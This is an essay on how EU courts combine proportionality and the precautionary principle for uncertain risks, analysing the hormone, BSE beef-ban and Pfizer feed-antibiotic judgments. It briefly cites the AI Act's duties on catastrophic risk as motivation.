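# Proportionality and the precautionary principle in EU law for uncertain catastrophic risks

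## The two principles, the courts and the problem of rare catastrophes

The precautionary principle and the principle of proportionality are general principles of European Union law that together determine how far public authorities may go to guard against dangers that science has not confirmed. The precautionary principle allows an authority to take protective measures before anyone has fully established whether a risk exists or how serious it is. Proportionality requires those measures to be suitable for their aim, no more onerous than the aim requires, and not excessive in their burdens. EU judges have worked out how the two principles apply together mostly in disputes over food, animal feed, medicines, pesticides and chemicals.

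Suppose some competent scientists think a product could one day kill a great many people, while others find this far-fetched. The product has never caused a disaster, nobody can state the probability that it will, and a safeguard would cost its makers hundreds of millions of euros. May an EU authority require the safeguard against a disaster that may never happen? The European Commission, the EU's executive, faces this kind of question under the AI Act, the EU's 2024 regulation on artificial intelligence. The act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose AI models to assess and mitigate large-scale risks, some of which are improbable or unquantified but could be catastrophic.

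### Proportionality and its three steps

The Treaty basis of proportionality is a single sentence in Article 5(4), in the *Common Provisions* of the Treaty on European Union. It limits the content and form of Union measures to what is "necessary to achieve the objectives of the Treaties". This wording covers little beyond necessity. The fuller test comes from case law, and the usual reference is the Court of Justice's *The Queen v Minister of Agriculture, Fisheries and Food* (1990), which lawyers call Fedesa after the animal-health federation that brought the case.

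In 1988 the Council, where ministers of the member states adopt EU laws, banned five hormones from livestock farming. National authorities had disagreed about whether the hormones endangered health. Fedesa and several companies argued that the ban was disproportionate, and the Court applied a test that it has repeated ever since. A ban on an economic activity is lawful only if it is appropriate and necessary for a legitimate objective. Where several appropriate measures exist, the authority must choose the least onerous, and the disadvantages must not be disproportionate to the aims. Lawyers usually break this test into three steps, and the industry objected under each.

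*Suitability* means that the measure can achieve its aim. The industry argued that a total ban was unsuitable because inspectors could not enforce it and it would create a dangerous black market. The Court accepted that tests cannot detect the banned hormones because all meat contains natural ones, but replied that other controls existed and that the Council had already imposed them. It also did not find it obvious that allowing only the "natural" hormones would keep cheaper, more dangerous substances off the market.

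A measure meets the *necessity* test if no less onerous measure would work as well. The industry proposed calming consumers with information and advice. The Court found the Council entitled to conclude that, given the needs of health protection, information and labelling would not remove the trade barriers that differing national rules had created.

*Balance*, also called proportionality in the strict sense, compares a measure's burdens with its aim. Here the industry pointed to considerable financial losses. The Court answered in one sentence, without weighing any figures, that the objectives were important enough to justify "even substantial negative financial consequences for certain traders".

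The industry lost on every step, partly because of how the judges defined their role. The Court of Justice held that the Treaty gives the legislature political responsibilities in agricultural policy, and therefore discretion, so a court can strike down a measure only if it is "manifestly inappropriate" to its objective. This means a challenger has to show more than that a better measure was available. The judges saw no need to order an inquiry into whether the hormones were safe, because it was enough that national authorities had reached different views.

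Whether a measure is necessary also depends heavily on how the authority describes its aim. If the aim is to reduce consumers' exposure to a substance, many measures less onerous than a ban will achieve it. If the aim is to prevent all exposure, a ban may be the only measure that does so, leaving no less onerous alternative to consider. Much of the argument in a proportionality case is therefore about who sets the aim and how strict it should be.

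### Where the precautionary principle comes from

The precautionary principle entered EU law through environmental policy. Federico Ferri's *The 'Antechamber' of Emergencies* (2025), an article in the *Nordic Journal of European Law*, traces precautionary approaches from national law, particularly in Germany, to international environmental law. Under Principle 15 of the 1992 Rio Declaration, states facing threats of "serious or irreversible damage" may not use a lack of full scientific certainty as a reason for postponing cost-effective measures. In the same year, the Maastricht Treaty added the principle to the European Treaty's article on the environment.

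That article is now *Article 191* (2012 text) of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, which sets out the Union's policies in detail. Article 191(2) bases environmental policy on the precautionary principle, without defining that principle, alongside preventive action, the correction of damage at source and the rule that the polluter should pay. Under Article 191(3), the Union must take account of available scientific and technical data when preparing its policy, and of the potential benefits and costs "of action or lack of action".

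The Court of Justice allowed precautionary measures in food cases well before the principle was in the Treaty. In 1981, as Ferri recounts, it upheld a Dutch ban on using a particular antibiotic to preserve cheese, although research on the danger was inconclusive. In 1984 it accepted national limits on micro-organisms in pasteurised milk products, including limits that protected only some particularly sensitive consumers. These rulings concerned the freedom of member states to restrict trade where no common EU rule existed, and did not yet establish what the EU's own institutions could do.

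The Court of Justice took that step in *United Kingdom v Commission* (1998), when it upheld a Commission ban on British beef exports over mad cow disease. It stated a general rule that, where the existence or extent of a risk to human health is uncertain, the institutions may take protective measures without waiting for the risk's reality and seriousness to become "fully apparent". The ban belonged to agricultural policy, so the Court justified applying an environmental principle by citing the Treaty's environment article, which lists human health among its objectives, aims at a high level of protection, calls for preventive action and requires other EU policies to take environmental protection into account. Elsewhere in the judgment, it relied on the Treaty's health article, which makes health protection part of every other policy.

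The judges' argument was somewhat loose. They cited preventive action, a phrase lawyers usually reserve for established dangers, and never named the precautionary principle, though it had been in the same article since the Maastricht Treaty. Ferri agrees with commentators who find the principle implicit in the reasoning, and treats the ruling as the real extension of the principle from the environment to health.

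Two judgments in 2002 strengthened the legal basis for the extension. Both came from the Court of First Instance, the lower EU court, which has been called the General Court since 2009. In *Alpharma Inc. v Council of the European Union* (2002), a case about antibiotics in animal feed, the court applied the principle by name to agricultural policy. Later that year, in *Artegodan*, a case about the withdrawal of medicines, it ranked precaution among the general principles of Community law, which apply even where the legislation in question does not mention them.

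The other development was legislative. The European Union's *Regulation (EC) No 178/2002* (2002), or General Food Law, contains the one definition of the principle in EU legislation. Its Article 7(1) has a sequence of conditions:

- an authority has assessed the available information;
- the assessment has identified a possibility of harmful effects on health;
- scientific uncertainty persists.

The authority may then adopt provisional measures necessary for the high level of health protection the EU has chosen, while it awaits the information for a more comprehensive assessment. Article 7(2) makes proportionality part of the definition by requiring that the measures restrict trade no more than that level of protection requires, taking into account technical and economic feasibility. The authority must also review the measures within a reasonable period. That period depends on the nature of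 the risk and the kind of information needed to resolve the uncertainty, so the regulation sets no fixed expiry date.

The definition covers only food and feed. In other fields, judges rely on the case law and use Article 7 as a model. The European Commission had offered broader guidance in its *Communication from the Commission on the precautionary principle* (2000), which described decision-makers as facing a dilemma between the freedoms of individuals and industry and the need to reduce the risk of harm.

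### Hazard, risk and uncertainty

Lawyers and scientists in this field distinguish between hazard and risk, which ordinary speech treats as the same thing. Under the European Union's food regulation, a *hazard* is an agent in food or feed, or a condition of it, with the potential to cause an adverse health effect. A *risk* is a function of the probability of that effect and its severity. Bacteria in a carton of milk are a hazard whether or not anyone drinks it, while the risk depends on how many bacteria there are, who drinks the milk and how ill they become.

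The regulation does not specify which function of probability and severity to use. The simplest is to multiply them, so a one in 10,000 chance each year that 100,000 people will die is the same risk as ten certain deaths a year, because both give ten expected deaths a year. The definition does not require an authority to treat the two alike, and many people would not. Someone has to decide what probability is too high for harm of a given severity, a threshold EU lawyers call the acceptable level of risk.

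Experts and politicians divide the work accordingly. *Risk assessment* is the scientific stage, which the food regulation splits into four steps: experts identify the hazard, determine how much of it does what harm, estimate how far people are exposed to it, and combine the results to characterise the risk. The General Court described the purpose in similar terms in *Pfizer*, another case on antibiotics in feed. According to *Precautionary Principle*, a note in the *German Law Journal*, the court said assessors must gauge both how likely a product is to harm health and how serious the harm would be.

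*Risk management* is the political stage, at which a public authority weighs the options, consults interested parties and chooses what to do. Assessors must be independent and objective. Managers must take the assessment into account but may go beyond it. The European Union (2002) recognised in the preamble to the food regulation that science alone cannot always provide everything needed for a decision, and listed societal, economic, traditional, ethical and environmental factors among the other legitimate considerations. The precautionary principle applies mainly at this stage, although it depends on what the scientists were able to find.

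All this works best when the odds are known. An insurer with a century of records can estimate how many houses in a town will burn next year, though not which ones. Uncertainty here means that assessors cannot produce such an estimate or cannot agree on one. It can arise at any of the four steps. In the Dutch milk case, nobody knew at what concentration the micro-organisms became dangerous, so the uncertainty was in characterising the hazard. In the cheese preservative case, it concerned exposure, since United Nations agencies were still planning studies of how much of the preservative people ingested from all sources when the Court ruled. With mad cow disease, the uncertainty was more basic, because it was unclear whether the disease could pass to humans at all.

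### Who can bring a case, and where

The Court of Justice of the European Union, in Luxembourg, consists of the Court of Justice and, below it, the General Court. Challenges to EU measures reach them mainly by two routes.

The direct route is the action for annulment, under *Article 263* (2012 text) of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union. It covers legislative acts and other acts of the institutions, except recommendations and opinions. A member state can bring the action without showing a particular interest, as the United Kingdom did over beef. A company can challenge only a decision addressed to it, an act that concerns it directly and individually (roughly, one that singles it out), or a general rule below the level of legislation that concerns it directly and needs no further implementing measures. Alpharma met the test of direct and individual concern when it challenged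 the regulation withdrawing the authorisation of its feed antibiotic.

Companies start in the General Court, as do member states when they sue the Commission, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *About the General Court*, although the beef case in the 1990s went straight to the Court of Justice. If the applicant wins, the law treats the annulled decision as though it had never existed, and the institution must deal with the consequences. In cases about fines, the judges can also raise or lower the amount. Under *Article 256* of the same treaty, the losing party may appeal to the Court of Justice on points of law only, so it generally cannot use an appeal to reargue what the scientific evidence showed.

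The indirect route starts in a national court, where a judge who doubts the validity or meaning of an EU act may refer the question to the EU courts under *Article 267* (2008 text). This route matters most to companies that object to a general law but cannot show that it singles them out. In Fedesa, the federation and its co-applicants challenged the British regulations that implemented the hormone ban, and the High Court in London referred seven questions about the directive's validity. References normally go to the Court of Justice, though the *Consolidated version of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union* allows the General Court to take them in specified areas.

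National measures also come before the Court of Justice when the Commission sues a member state for breaching EU law. The European Parliament's *Competences of the Court of Justice of the European Union* lists this procedure among the Court's direct proceedings. The Netherlands lost such a case in 2004 over a precautionary restriction, mainly because the Dutch assessment lacked scientific data, according to Ferri.

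### Why rare catastrophes are difficult

Rare catastrophes make both principles harder to apply. Risk assessors normally start from past harm, such as sick patients or contaminated batches. For a disaster that has never happened, they have to rely on experiments, near misses and models, and a food regulator applying Article 7 would still need an assessment that identified a possible harm. Experts will then disagree about the probability, and their disagreement can matter more than anything else in the balance. If the disaster would kill a million people, a yearly probability of one in a hundred means 10,000 expected deaths a year, while one in a million means one. The same safeguard could look cheap on the first estimate and extravagant on the second. Necessity is also hard to judge, because nobody can measure how much protection a cheaper safeguard would give up against an event that never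 appears in the data. The loss may also be irreversible, which is hard to reconcile with a provisional measure that the authority corrects as knowledge improves. A company that loses three years of sales to a needless ban can usually return to the market, but an authority that wrongly fails to act may discover its mistake only when the catastrophe happens.

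## How the Court judged the 1996 ban on British beef exports

Bovine spongiform encephalopathy (BSE), or mad cow disease, is a fatal brain disease of cattle that vets first detected in the United Kingdom in 1986. Scientists thought it came from cattle feed made with the remains of sheep that had scrapie, a related disease. An infected animal could look healthy for several years, during which no test could detect the disease. The UK government banned the suspect feed for cattle in 1988. In 1989 it banned the offal most likely to carry the infection, such as spinal cord, from human food, although it was still only a hypothesis that people could catch BSE.

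### What scientists knew in March 1996

On 20 March 1996 SEAC, the UK government's independent advisory committee on BSE, reported ten cases of a new variant of Creutzfeldt-Jakob disease, a fatal and incurable brain disease that mainly affects older people. All ten patients were under 42. SEAC had no direct evidence of a link to BSE, but with no credible alternative it called exposure to BSE before the 1989 offal ban "the most likely explanation".

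In the same statement, SEAC recommended deboning the carcasses of cattle over 30 months old and keeping meat and bone meal out of all farm animals' feed. The committee thought that if the government did this, the risk from eating beef was likely to be extremely small, according to the *Opinion of Advocate General Tesauro* (Tesauro, 1997), the independent advice that the judges received before ruling. The government adopted the feed rule that day and went further on meat, banning the sale of beef from cattle over 30 months old for human consumption.

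Two days later the EU's Scientific Veterinary Committee concluded that the available data could not prove that BSE passes to humans. It recommended extending the UK's deboning rule to trade between member states and taking suitable measures on feed. It did not propose an export ban, though it said it would welcome any measure against the risk. One member added a note that scientists could not be confident muscle meat was safe, because the data came from only nine cattle. On 24 March SEAC explained that nobody could measure the risk precisely because, among other things, scientists did not know how well the species barrier protected people, how much infection lay in tissues below the level tests could detect, or whether there was a safe dose.

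The Commission acted on 27 March, after several countries had closed their markets. It prohibited the UK from exporting live cattle, semen, embryos, beef, mammalian meat and bone meal, and cattle products that might enter food, feed, medicines or cosmetics. The ban covered exports to all countries. The Commission defended its focus on the UK by pointing out that 99.7% of confirmed BSE cases had occurred there (the judges had used 97.9% in an earlier order). It also asked the Court of Justice to consider the ban together with a package of market support, income support and research costing about 2.5 billion ECU, the accounting unit that preceded the euro.

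### Whether the Commission could act at all

The UK government sued to annul the ban. The National Farmers' Union and nine businesses challenged it in the High Court in London, which asked the Court of Justice whether the ban was valid. The Court decided both cases on 5 May 1998, and its reasoning in the farmers' case, *The Queen v Ministry of Agriculture, Fisheries and Food* (1998), is almost word for word the same as in the government's case.

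The Commission had relied on two veterinary directives that allowed it to take "the necessary measures" against a disease likely to be a serious hazard to animals or people. The UK objected that there was no new outbreak, since BSE was ten years old and existing controls were already based on the assumption that humans might catch it. The Court of Justice replied that new information can justify action against an old disease if it significantly changes what people know about it. The UK also argued that the Commission's real purpose was to calm consumers and rescue the beef market, since the preamble to the ban mentioned consumer concern. The judges read the preamble as a whole and found that the Commission was mainly concerned about transmission to humans.

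### The reasoning, product by product

The judges repeated the three-step proportionality test from Fedesa but asked only whether the ban was "manifestly inappropriate". They noted the great uncertainty in March 1996 and stated the rule that institutions need not wait until a risk is fully apparent. They then considered each product in turn, giving reasons that vary considerably in strength.

**Live animals.** Earlier EU rules already stopped most exports of live cattle, so the new ban affected only calves under six months old whose mothers were not known or suspected to have BSE. The UK said these calves had never eaten the suspect feed. The judges noted that scientists did not know whether cows passed the disease to their calves, and that the UK had no system for tagging and tracking cattle, so nobody could be sure that a given mother was healthy.

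The Court of Justice's *Order of the Court* (1996), an earlier ruling in the same case, shows that these two gaps made each other worse. By October 1995 the UK had confirmed BSE in 933 calves born to infected mothers after the feed ban. Some farmers had kept using the banned feed for at least five years, so researchers could not tell whether the calves had caught the disease from their mothers or their feed. In about 11,000 other cases, the authorities could not identify the herd of origin.

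In assessing the ban on beef, the judges treated every animal over six months old as potentially infected because the disease has a long incubation period. British slaughterhouses were supposed to remove the dangerous tissue, but unannounced inspections, which began only in May 1995, found widespread failures. According to the Court of Justice's 1996 order, 48% of slaughterhouses were not complying fully in September 1995 and 34% in October. Some failures concerned the separation of heads and spinal cords. The judges also noted that all meat contains some nervous and lymphatic tissue and that one member of the veterinary committee had refused to rule out a danger from muscle. The UK cited research that had found no detectable infection in muscle, even from sick animals, but the judges did not discuss it.

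The Court of Justice gave a single sentence of reasoning on semen and embryos, saying that nobody had definitively ruled out transmission from parent to offspring. The Commission could point to evidence that scrapie spreads this way to support the ban on embryos, but for semen it had little more than unfinished research and the lack of a recent scientific opinion.

The judges found that the Commission had shown "appropriate caution" by banning the export of tallow and gelatin until it had examined the whole situation. They cited no evidence that either product was dangerous.

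For exports outside the EU, the uncertainty was about what traders would do. The judges thought that import controls could not wholly prevent British beef from returning to the EU in another form. The Commission had argued that these exports were at most about 5% of UK beef production, a fairly small sacrifice to make the ban fully effective. Tesauro noted that fraud had occurred after the ban began.

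For beef and live animals, the ban rested at least as much on doubts about British controls as on doubts about the biology of the disease. This matters for the necessity test because a government can often fix its controls long before scientists establish how a disease spreads, and a milder measure may then be enough.

### Why the milder measures failed

The UK proposed three alternatives. The Commission could have banned the riskiest cattle tissues throughout the EU, extended the UK's ban on beef from older cattle to the whole EU, or extended that ban and also set stricter export conditions for beef from younger animals. The farmers suggested certificates or labels for meat from herds that had never had BSE and had eaten no animal protein. For sales outside the EU, they proposed a certification system and a ban on re-importing the meat.

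The Commission argued that an EU-wide ban on risky tissue would take a long time to implement and achieve little, since other member states had hardly any BSE. It also did not trust the British controls on which certification depended. The Court of Justice dealt with all the UK's alternatives in one paragraph and did not compare any of them with the ban. It held that, because the risk was serious and the situation urgent, a temporary general ban was not manifestly inappropriate.

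Advocate General Tesauro called the UK's alternatives "too vague to be seriously taken into consideration", but accepted that a ban limited to herds with BSE would have been adequate if the UK had been able to mark its cattle and track their movements reliably. The UK could not do this because it had recorded only animals that had BSE or were suspected of having it.

The UK's best objection was probably that the ban was unsuitable. It argued that sealing off a territory works against a fast-spreading airborne infection such as foot-and-mouth disease, but is useless against a disease that cattle catch from feed. The judges answered this only indirectly, by noting that the directives provided for containment. The ban was suitable for protecting consumers abroad, because it kept possibly infected meat away from them. It did nothing for people in Britain, who could still buy beef from younger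 cattle. Tesauro answered that the directives covered trade between member states and gave the Commission no power over domestic sales.

### Urgency, seriousness and the temporary form

The judges relied on urgency, seriousness and the ban's temporary nature together, and did not say how much weight each carried. Urgency mattered most for the products with the least evidence of danger. The Commission made its decision one week after SEAC's statement, too soon to obtain new opinions on semen, tallow and gelatin. With six months to prepare, it would have struggled to defend banning gelatin when it could cite no specific danger. The ban on beef would probably have survived without urgency, given the state of the slaughterhouses.

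The seriousness of the risk strongly affected how the Court balanced health against economic cost. When the UK sued in May 1996, it also asked the judges to suspend the ban until they ruled. It said that its exports of cattle and beef products had been worth over ECU 840 million in 1995, that losses could exceed ECU 1.2 billion a year and that some 55,000 jobs were under immediate threat. The Court refused on 12 July. It accepted that the industry had suffered severe damage, some of it perhaps irreparable, but doubted that the ban was the main cause, because demand had collapsed a week before it was imposed. It added that even if the ban was to blame, suspending it could cause harm to public health that no later judgment could undo. Since BSE was the most likely explanation of a fatal disease, the judges wrote, "there can be no hesitation". In their 1998 findings on proportionality, they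 did not mention the industry's losses.

The ban had no end date, but its preamble described it as a temporary emergency measure that the Commission would have to review, and the judges relied on this too in the Commission's favour. The UK had also challenged the Commission's statements in April and May 1996 that it would not yet lift the ban, or would lift it only for some products. The Court of Justice declared that part of the case inadmissible because the statements had no legal effect. It therefore judged the ban as it stood on 27 March 1996 and never decided whether the Commission had kept it in force for too long.

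### Lifting the ban, and France's refusal

The Commission's review produced results quickly for some products. The veterinary committee cleared semen in April 1996, and the Commission lifted that part of the ban on 11 June. It also agreed to release gelatin and tallow once manufacturers used approved methods and inspectors had checked them. Beef took much longer. The Court of Justice's *Commission v France* (2001) recounts that the Council first allowed exports from certified herds in Northern Ireland, which resumed in June 1998. From 1 August 1999, a second scheme admitted beef from anywhere in the UK if the animal was between six and 30 months old and had a full record of its movements, and if its mother was known, had not developed BSE and had lived at least six months after the birth. These conditions filled the gaps the judges had identified in 1998. Once the UK could trace its cattle,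 something close to the farmers' certification proposal became workable.

France refused to admit this beef. Its food safety agency described the remaining risks as plausible but not currently quantifiable, while the EU's scientific committee found British beef under the scheme at least as safe as other member states' beef. The Commission sued, and in December 2001 the Court of Justice held that France had broken EU law, without deciding which scientists were right. A member state that thinks an EU decision is unlawful must challenge it directly and cannot simply disobey it and raise the objection later as a defence. (France did bring a direct challenge years afterwards, against relaxed rules on similar diseases in sheep and goats.)

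The Commission won only in part. The Court found France at fault for refusing correctly labelled beef after 30 December 1999, but not for refusing British meat that firms in other member states had cut, processed or repackaged without a distinctive mark, because EU law did not yet guarantee that anyone could trace and recall such meat.

### The death toll and the question of hindsight

Experiments have since confirmed that BSE causes variant Creutzfeldt-Jakob disease, according to Ritchie, Peden and Barria's *Variant CJD* (2021). The number of victims has stayed low. *Estimating future variant Creutzfeldt-Jakob disease cases in the UK* (2025) counts 232 cases worldwide, 178 of them in the UK, with a peak in 2000 and the last known British death in 2016.

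For years nobody could have predicted with any confidence how many people would develop variant Creutzfeldt-Jakob disease. In March 1996 SEAC said it was too early to forecast the number of cases. Five years later, when nearly 200,000 cattle had caught BSE, Brown, Will and colleagues (2001), in *Bovine spongiform encephalopathy and variant Creutzfeldt-Jakob disease*, still thought the size of the human epidemic impossible to predict, and warned that large numbers of apparently healthy people might be incubating the disease. Garske and Ghani (2010), in *Uncertainty in the Tail of the Variant Creutzfeldt-Jakob Disease Epidemic*, estimated that cases still to come in the UK would peak at about 11 a year, but with a 95% interval from 1 to 65.

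The low toll does not count against the ban legally, because the judges assessed the ban on what the Commission knew when it acted. Tesauro made the same point about semen and gelatin, arguing that lifting a ban later does not show that it was unnecessary at the start. There is also a good scientific reason not to blame the Commission. A 2017 review, *Creutzfeldt-Jakob disease*, suggests that the epidemic may have stayed small because of a significant barrier to infection between cattle and humans. SEAC had listed the strength of that barrier as an unknown in 1996, and if it had been weak, the same decision would have looked late.

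The low toll does not show that the ban worked, either. People in Britain had eaten infected beef mainly in the 1980s and early 1990s, before the ban, and the rules on feed and offal probably prevented more infections than the export ban did. In hindsight, this gives some support to the UK's argument that the danger lay mostly in the past. Some uncertainty about the disease remains. In August 2026 vets confirmed BSE in a cow in south-west Scotland (Case, 2026, *Classical BSE case confirmed in Dumfries and Galloway*), and months of enquiries failed to establish how the animal had caught it (FarmingUK, 2026, *Investigators unable to trace source of Scottish BSE case*).

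### What the judgment left open

The Court has since applied the 1998 rule well beyond food safety. Ferri describes a 2016 case about a bacterium infecting olive trees in southern Italy. The Commission had ordered Italy to remove every plant that could host the bacterium within 100 metres of an infected one, including plants with no symptoms, although the EU's food safety authority had not proved that the bacterium was killing the trees. The Court upheld the order, repeating its words about risks to human health even though the dispute concerned plant health. In 2023 it relied on the precautionary principle again in a case about Belgium's COVID-19 travel restrictions.

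Ferri concludes from such cases that precaution lets authorities treat a situation as an emergency before it has clearly become one, and that judges will mostly defer to them. Ferri wants the Court to say more about how soon a risk must be likely to materialise, and how strict and how long provisional measures may be. The beef judgment gives little guidance on these questions.

The judgment also sets no minimum of evidence. The Court of Justice called the link between BSE and the human disease a "possibility" in one paragraph and a "probable link" in another, and it upheld the ban on tallow and gelatin without citing any evidence against either product. A regulator could read the case as permission to act whenever nobody has ruled out a danger. A company could reply that the judges had a respected committee's view that BSE was the most likely cause of a fatal disease, and that they let the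 Commission include the doubtful products only because those products came from the same cattle.

The company could also point out that the harm had arguably begun before the ban. Ten people had already fallen ill and a large epidemic was under way in cattle, so the uncertainty was about what had caused those illnesses and how many more would follow. The judges therefore did not have to decide what an authority may do about a disaster that has not yet had any victims.

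## How much evidence a precautionary measure needs

Four years after the beef judgment, the lower EU court, the Court of First Instance, had to decide in *Pfizer Animal Health v Council* whether an authority may act against a harm that has no known victims. The case concerned virginiamycin, an antibiotic that farmers had been feeding to healthy animals for more than thirty years. Small doses brought poultry, pigs and calves to slaughter weight sooner and on less feed. In December 1998 the Council withdrew the authorisation of virginiamycin and three other feed antibiotics, fearing that their use on farms would make human medicines less effective. Pfizer, the world's only producer of virginiamycin, sued to annul the ban. The court ruled on 11 September 2002, the same day it decided Alpharma's parallel case about bacitracin zinc, another of the banned antibiotics.

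### From animal feed to the hospital ward

Virginiamycin belongs to the streptogramins, a family that also includes two human medicines. French doctors had used one, pristinamycin, for thirty years. The other, Synercid, was new and did not yet have EU authorisation. Doctors did not use either drug much, but dangerous infections resistant to vancomycin, the main treatment, were becoming more common in hospitals. For patients with these infections, a streptogramin might be the last resort.

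Farm use could make that last resort ineffective only through a chain of events. Virginiamycin had to favour resistant bacteria in animals, and those bacteria also had to resist the streptogramins used in people. The bacteria then had to move into the human gut or pass a resistance gene to bacteria already there. Finally, a patient had to need a streptogramin that no longer worked. Researchers had observed resistance in treated animals and had many signs of cross-resistance to the human drugs. But both sides accepted that, when the Council acted, nobody had proved that streptogramin resistance passed from animals to people (paragraph 41). Specialists broadly agreed that overuse by doctors was the main cause of antibiotic resistance in people.

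Denmark banned virginiamycin from feed in January 1998, relying on a report by its state veterinary laboratory. The laboratory cited a resistance gene, satA, which researchers had found in bacteria from farm animals and in bacteria that had infected hospital patients in France. The laboratory thought resistant bacteria could very likely pass from animals to people, and it could not rule out that the gene also moved between bacteria. It conceded that there was no serious threat at the time, because Danish doctors did not use streptogramins.

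The Commission asked its Scientific Committee on Animal Nutrition (SCAN) for an opinion. In July 1998 SCAN found no new evidence of transfer and concluded that virginiamycin posed no immediate risk to public health in Denmark. Danish monitoring had detected no cases of the vancomycin-resistant gut bacterium that streptogramins were meant to treat. SCAN was also largely unpersuaded by the satA finding. The gene was present in only a minority of the animal strains but in a much larger share of the resistant human strains. This difference might be due to small samples or poor test materials, or it might mean that farm animals mostly carried a built-in form of resistance that spreads less easily than the acquired form found in people.

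SCAN shared Denmark's concern about a reservoir of resistance genes in animals, but thought a full assessment had to wait until someone had measured how much resistance moved from livestock to people. It was firmly convinced that no harm would occur in the meantime, and very probably not for some years afterwards. It also thought monitoring would detect any significant rise in resistance.

A week later Denmark told the member states' representatives about a new experiment in which Danish researchers had studied whether satA could pass between strains of the gut bacterium inside live rats. Denmark said the results supported the idea that transfer happens under natural conditions. SCAN looked at the study in November and recorded in one sentence of its minutes that the paper added nothing new. Six weeks later the Council adopted the ban, which it described as an interim measure, and told the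 Commission to re-examine it before the end of 2000 in light of further research and monitoring.

### The two limits

The court applied the rule from the beef case (paragraph 140) and concluded that the institutions did not have to wait for the harm to happen (paragraph 141). Nor did their risk assessment have to provide conclusive evidence that the risk was real or of how bad the effects would be (paragraph 142).

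The other limit, in paragraph 143, is that an authority may not base a preventive measure on a "purely hypothetical approach to the risk", which the court explained as one founded on "mere conjecture which has not been scientifically verified". The court cited a 2001 ruling on Norway's refusal to admit cornflakes with added vitamins and iron, made by the EFTA Court, which applies the EU's market rules to Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein. Paragraph 144 restates the limit as a positive requirement that the scientific data available when the authority acts adequately back up the risk, even if they do not fully demonstrate it. The Court of First Instance repeated both limits in Alpharma, at paragraphs 155 and 156.

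The court set the second limit because nobody can prove that a feed antibiotic carries no risk, now or in the future (paragraph 145). If a bare possibility of harm were enough, an authority could ban every such product, and no producer could rebut the case for a ban. Pfizer had called this a "zero risk" test and warned that it would soon paralyse innovation. Even the Council agreed that it could not withdraw an authorisation on that basis. The court added that a hypothetical approach was especially inappropriate for products that had passed a safety review before going on sale, since such a review is itself a form of precaution.

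Pfizer argued that the institutions had to show that the risk was probable, and that society should accept truly minute risks in return for a product's benefits. The court adopted neither position. Under paragraph 165, the institutions had to show that they had acted after as thorough a scientific assessment as the circumstances allowed, and that it gave them enough scientific information to conclude, on an objective basis, that virginiamycin posed a risk. An authority can therefore act without proving that a product is dangerous, but it cannot simply order the producer to prove safety.

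That leaves a wide range between conjecture and proof, and the court did not quantify how much support is enough. *Multi-Case Review of the Application of the Precautionary Principle* (Garnett and Parsons, 2017) examined how consistently EU laws and rulings have used the principle and found that the conditions for invoking it were poorly defined.

### What the authority must do before it acts

The court left the amount of evidence vague but was stricter about how an authority obtains it. It reasoned that procedural guarantees matter even more than usual when the institutions act on precaution, because they can then damage legally protected interests, sometimes severely, on the basis of incomplete knowledge (paragraphs 170 and 171).

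The authority must have experts carry out the scientific assessment (paragraph 157). Their advice must meet standards of excellence, independence and transparency (paragraph 159), and the authority must use the best available data and the latest international research (paragraph 158). It does not need a complete assessment, which might take years of research, because requiring one would leave the principle without effect (paragraph 160). It may wait for better evidence or act on what it has (paragraph 161). But the experts must give it information reliable enough for it to understand the scientific question and make an informed decision (paragraph 162).

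The "as thorough as possible" standard depends on the time and data available. A regulator with one week to act, like the Commission in the beef crisis, can meet it with much less evidence than a regulator that has had the file for a year. The standard also applies to the EU's own assessment. Pfizer criticised gaps in Denmark's original file, but the court replied that even if those gaps made the Danish ban unlawful, they would not make the EU ban unlawful, because the Commission had to carry out its own assessment (paragraph 184).

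### Why the Council could overrule its scientists

Pfizer accepted that SCAN's opinion did not bind the institutions, but two industry federations supporting it argued that it did. The court held that a committee like SCAN only advises, by analysing the facts so that the institution can make an informed decision (paragraph 197). The institution must then assess the opinion's value as evidence by checking whether its reasoning is complete, consistent and relevant (paragraph 198).

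An institution that rejects the opinion must explain why, with reasoning of at least the same scientific level as the opinion (paragraph 199). It can obtain a further opinion from the same committee or rely on other evidence of at least equal weight. If it rejects only part of the opinion, it can build on the parts of the committee's reasoning that it accepts. This last option mattered most to the Council, which had commissioned no rival assessment. The Council used SCAN's analysis, including its concern about resistance genes in animals, to reach a different conclusion. The court agreed that SCAN had in substance confirmed a hazard, but found the data insufficient for a full risk assessment (paragraph 220).

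The court also gave a constitutional reason. The Commission answers to the European Parliament, while the members of SCAN answer to no electorate. The court wrote in paragraph 201, "Scientific legitimacy is not a sufficient basis for the exercise of public authority." Segnana (2002) likewise argues in *The Precautionary Principle* that when the science is uncertain, political bodies, not scientists, should decide whether society should accept the risk.

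Part of the disagreement between SCAN and the Council fits this division of labour. SCAN had said that nobody could yet quantify the transfer of resistance, and whether to wait for the figures is a political choice. The Council could less easily set aside SCAN's forecast that no harm would appear for years, because that was a scientific judgment. It could answer the forecast only by showing that the evidence of a link was strong enough to act on, or that waiting was dangerous even if the forecast proved right.

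The duty to give reasons also means that an authority cannot treat its advisers' opinions as irrelevant. At the hearing, the Council's representatives said that nothing SCAN wrote could influence the Council's position. The court said this was wrong (paragraph 195). The Council had endorsed the Commission's proposal, which rested mainly on SCAN's opinion, so the Council was bound by that assessment too.

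### The missing opinion on the rats

The institutions' procedure was weakest where they relied on the rat study without a proper expert opinion. The legislation did not require them to consult SCAN before withdrawing an authorisation. But the court held that, where the facts are particularly complex, they may act without SCAN's opinion only in exceptional circumstances and with adequate guarantees of scientific objectivity (paragraph 270).

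Segnana explains that SCAN's single sentence did not count as an opinion because the committee had not adopted it under its own rules and had given no reasons (paragraphs 274 and 275). The institutions also could not rely on the discussion in the Standing Committee, the body of member state representatives to which Denmark had presented the study. Its members are not independent scientists, and it does not publish its analysis (paragraphs 285 to 287).

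The court nevertheless excused the gap because the institutions already had SCAN's July opinion, Denmark's data and Pfizer's comments, which made them "sufficiently well informed" to take the study into account (paragraph 298). Segnana describes the approach as lenient but broadly right, since it holds the institutions to a scientific assessment without overburdening them. But these circumstances were not very exceptional. In most disputed bans the authority will have an earlier opinion, a national file and the company's objections. If that is enough, the exception could apply to many of the cases the rule covers.

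The court went further in Alpharma's case, where the institutions had never asked SCAN about bacitracin zinc. It let them rely on SCAN's opinions about the other antibiotics and on reports by international, EU and national bodies about resistance in general. An authority can therefore support a measure partly by analogy, using what scientists know about similar products.

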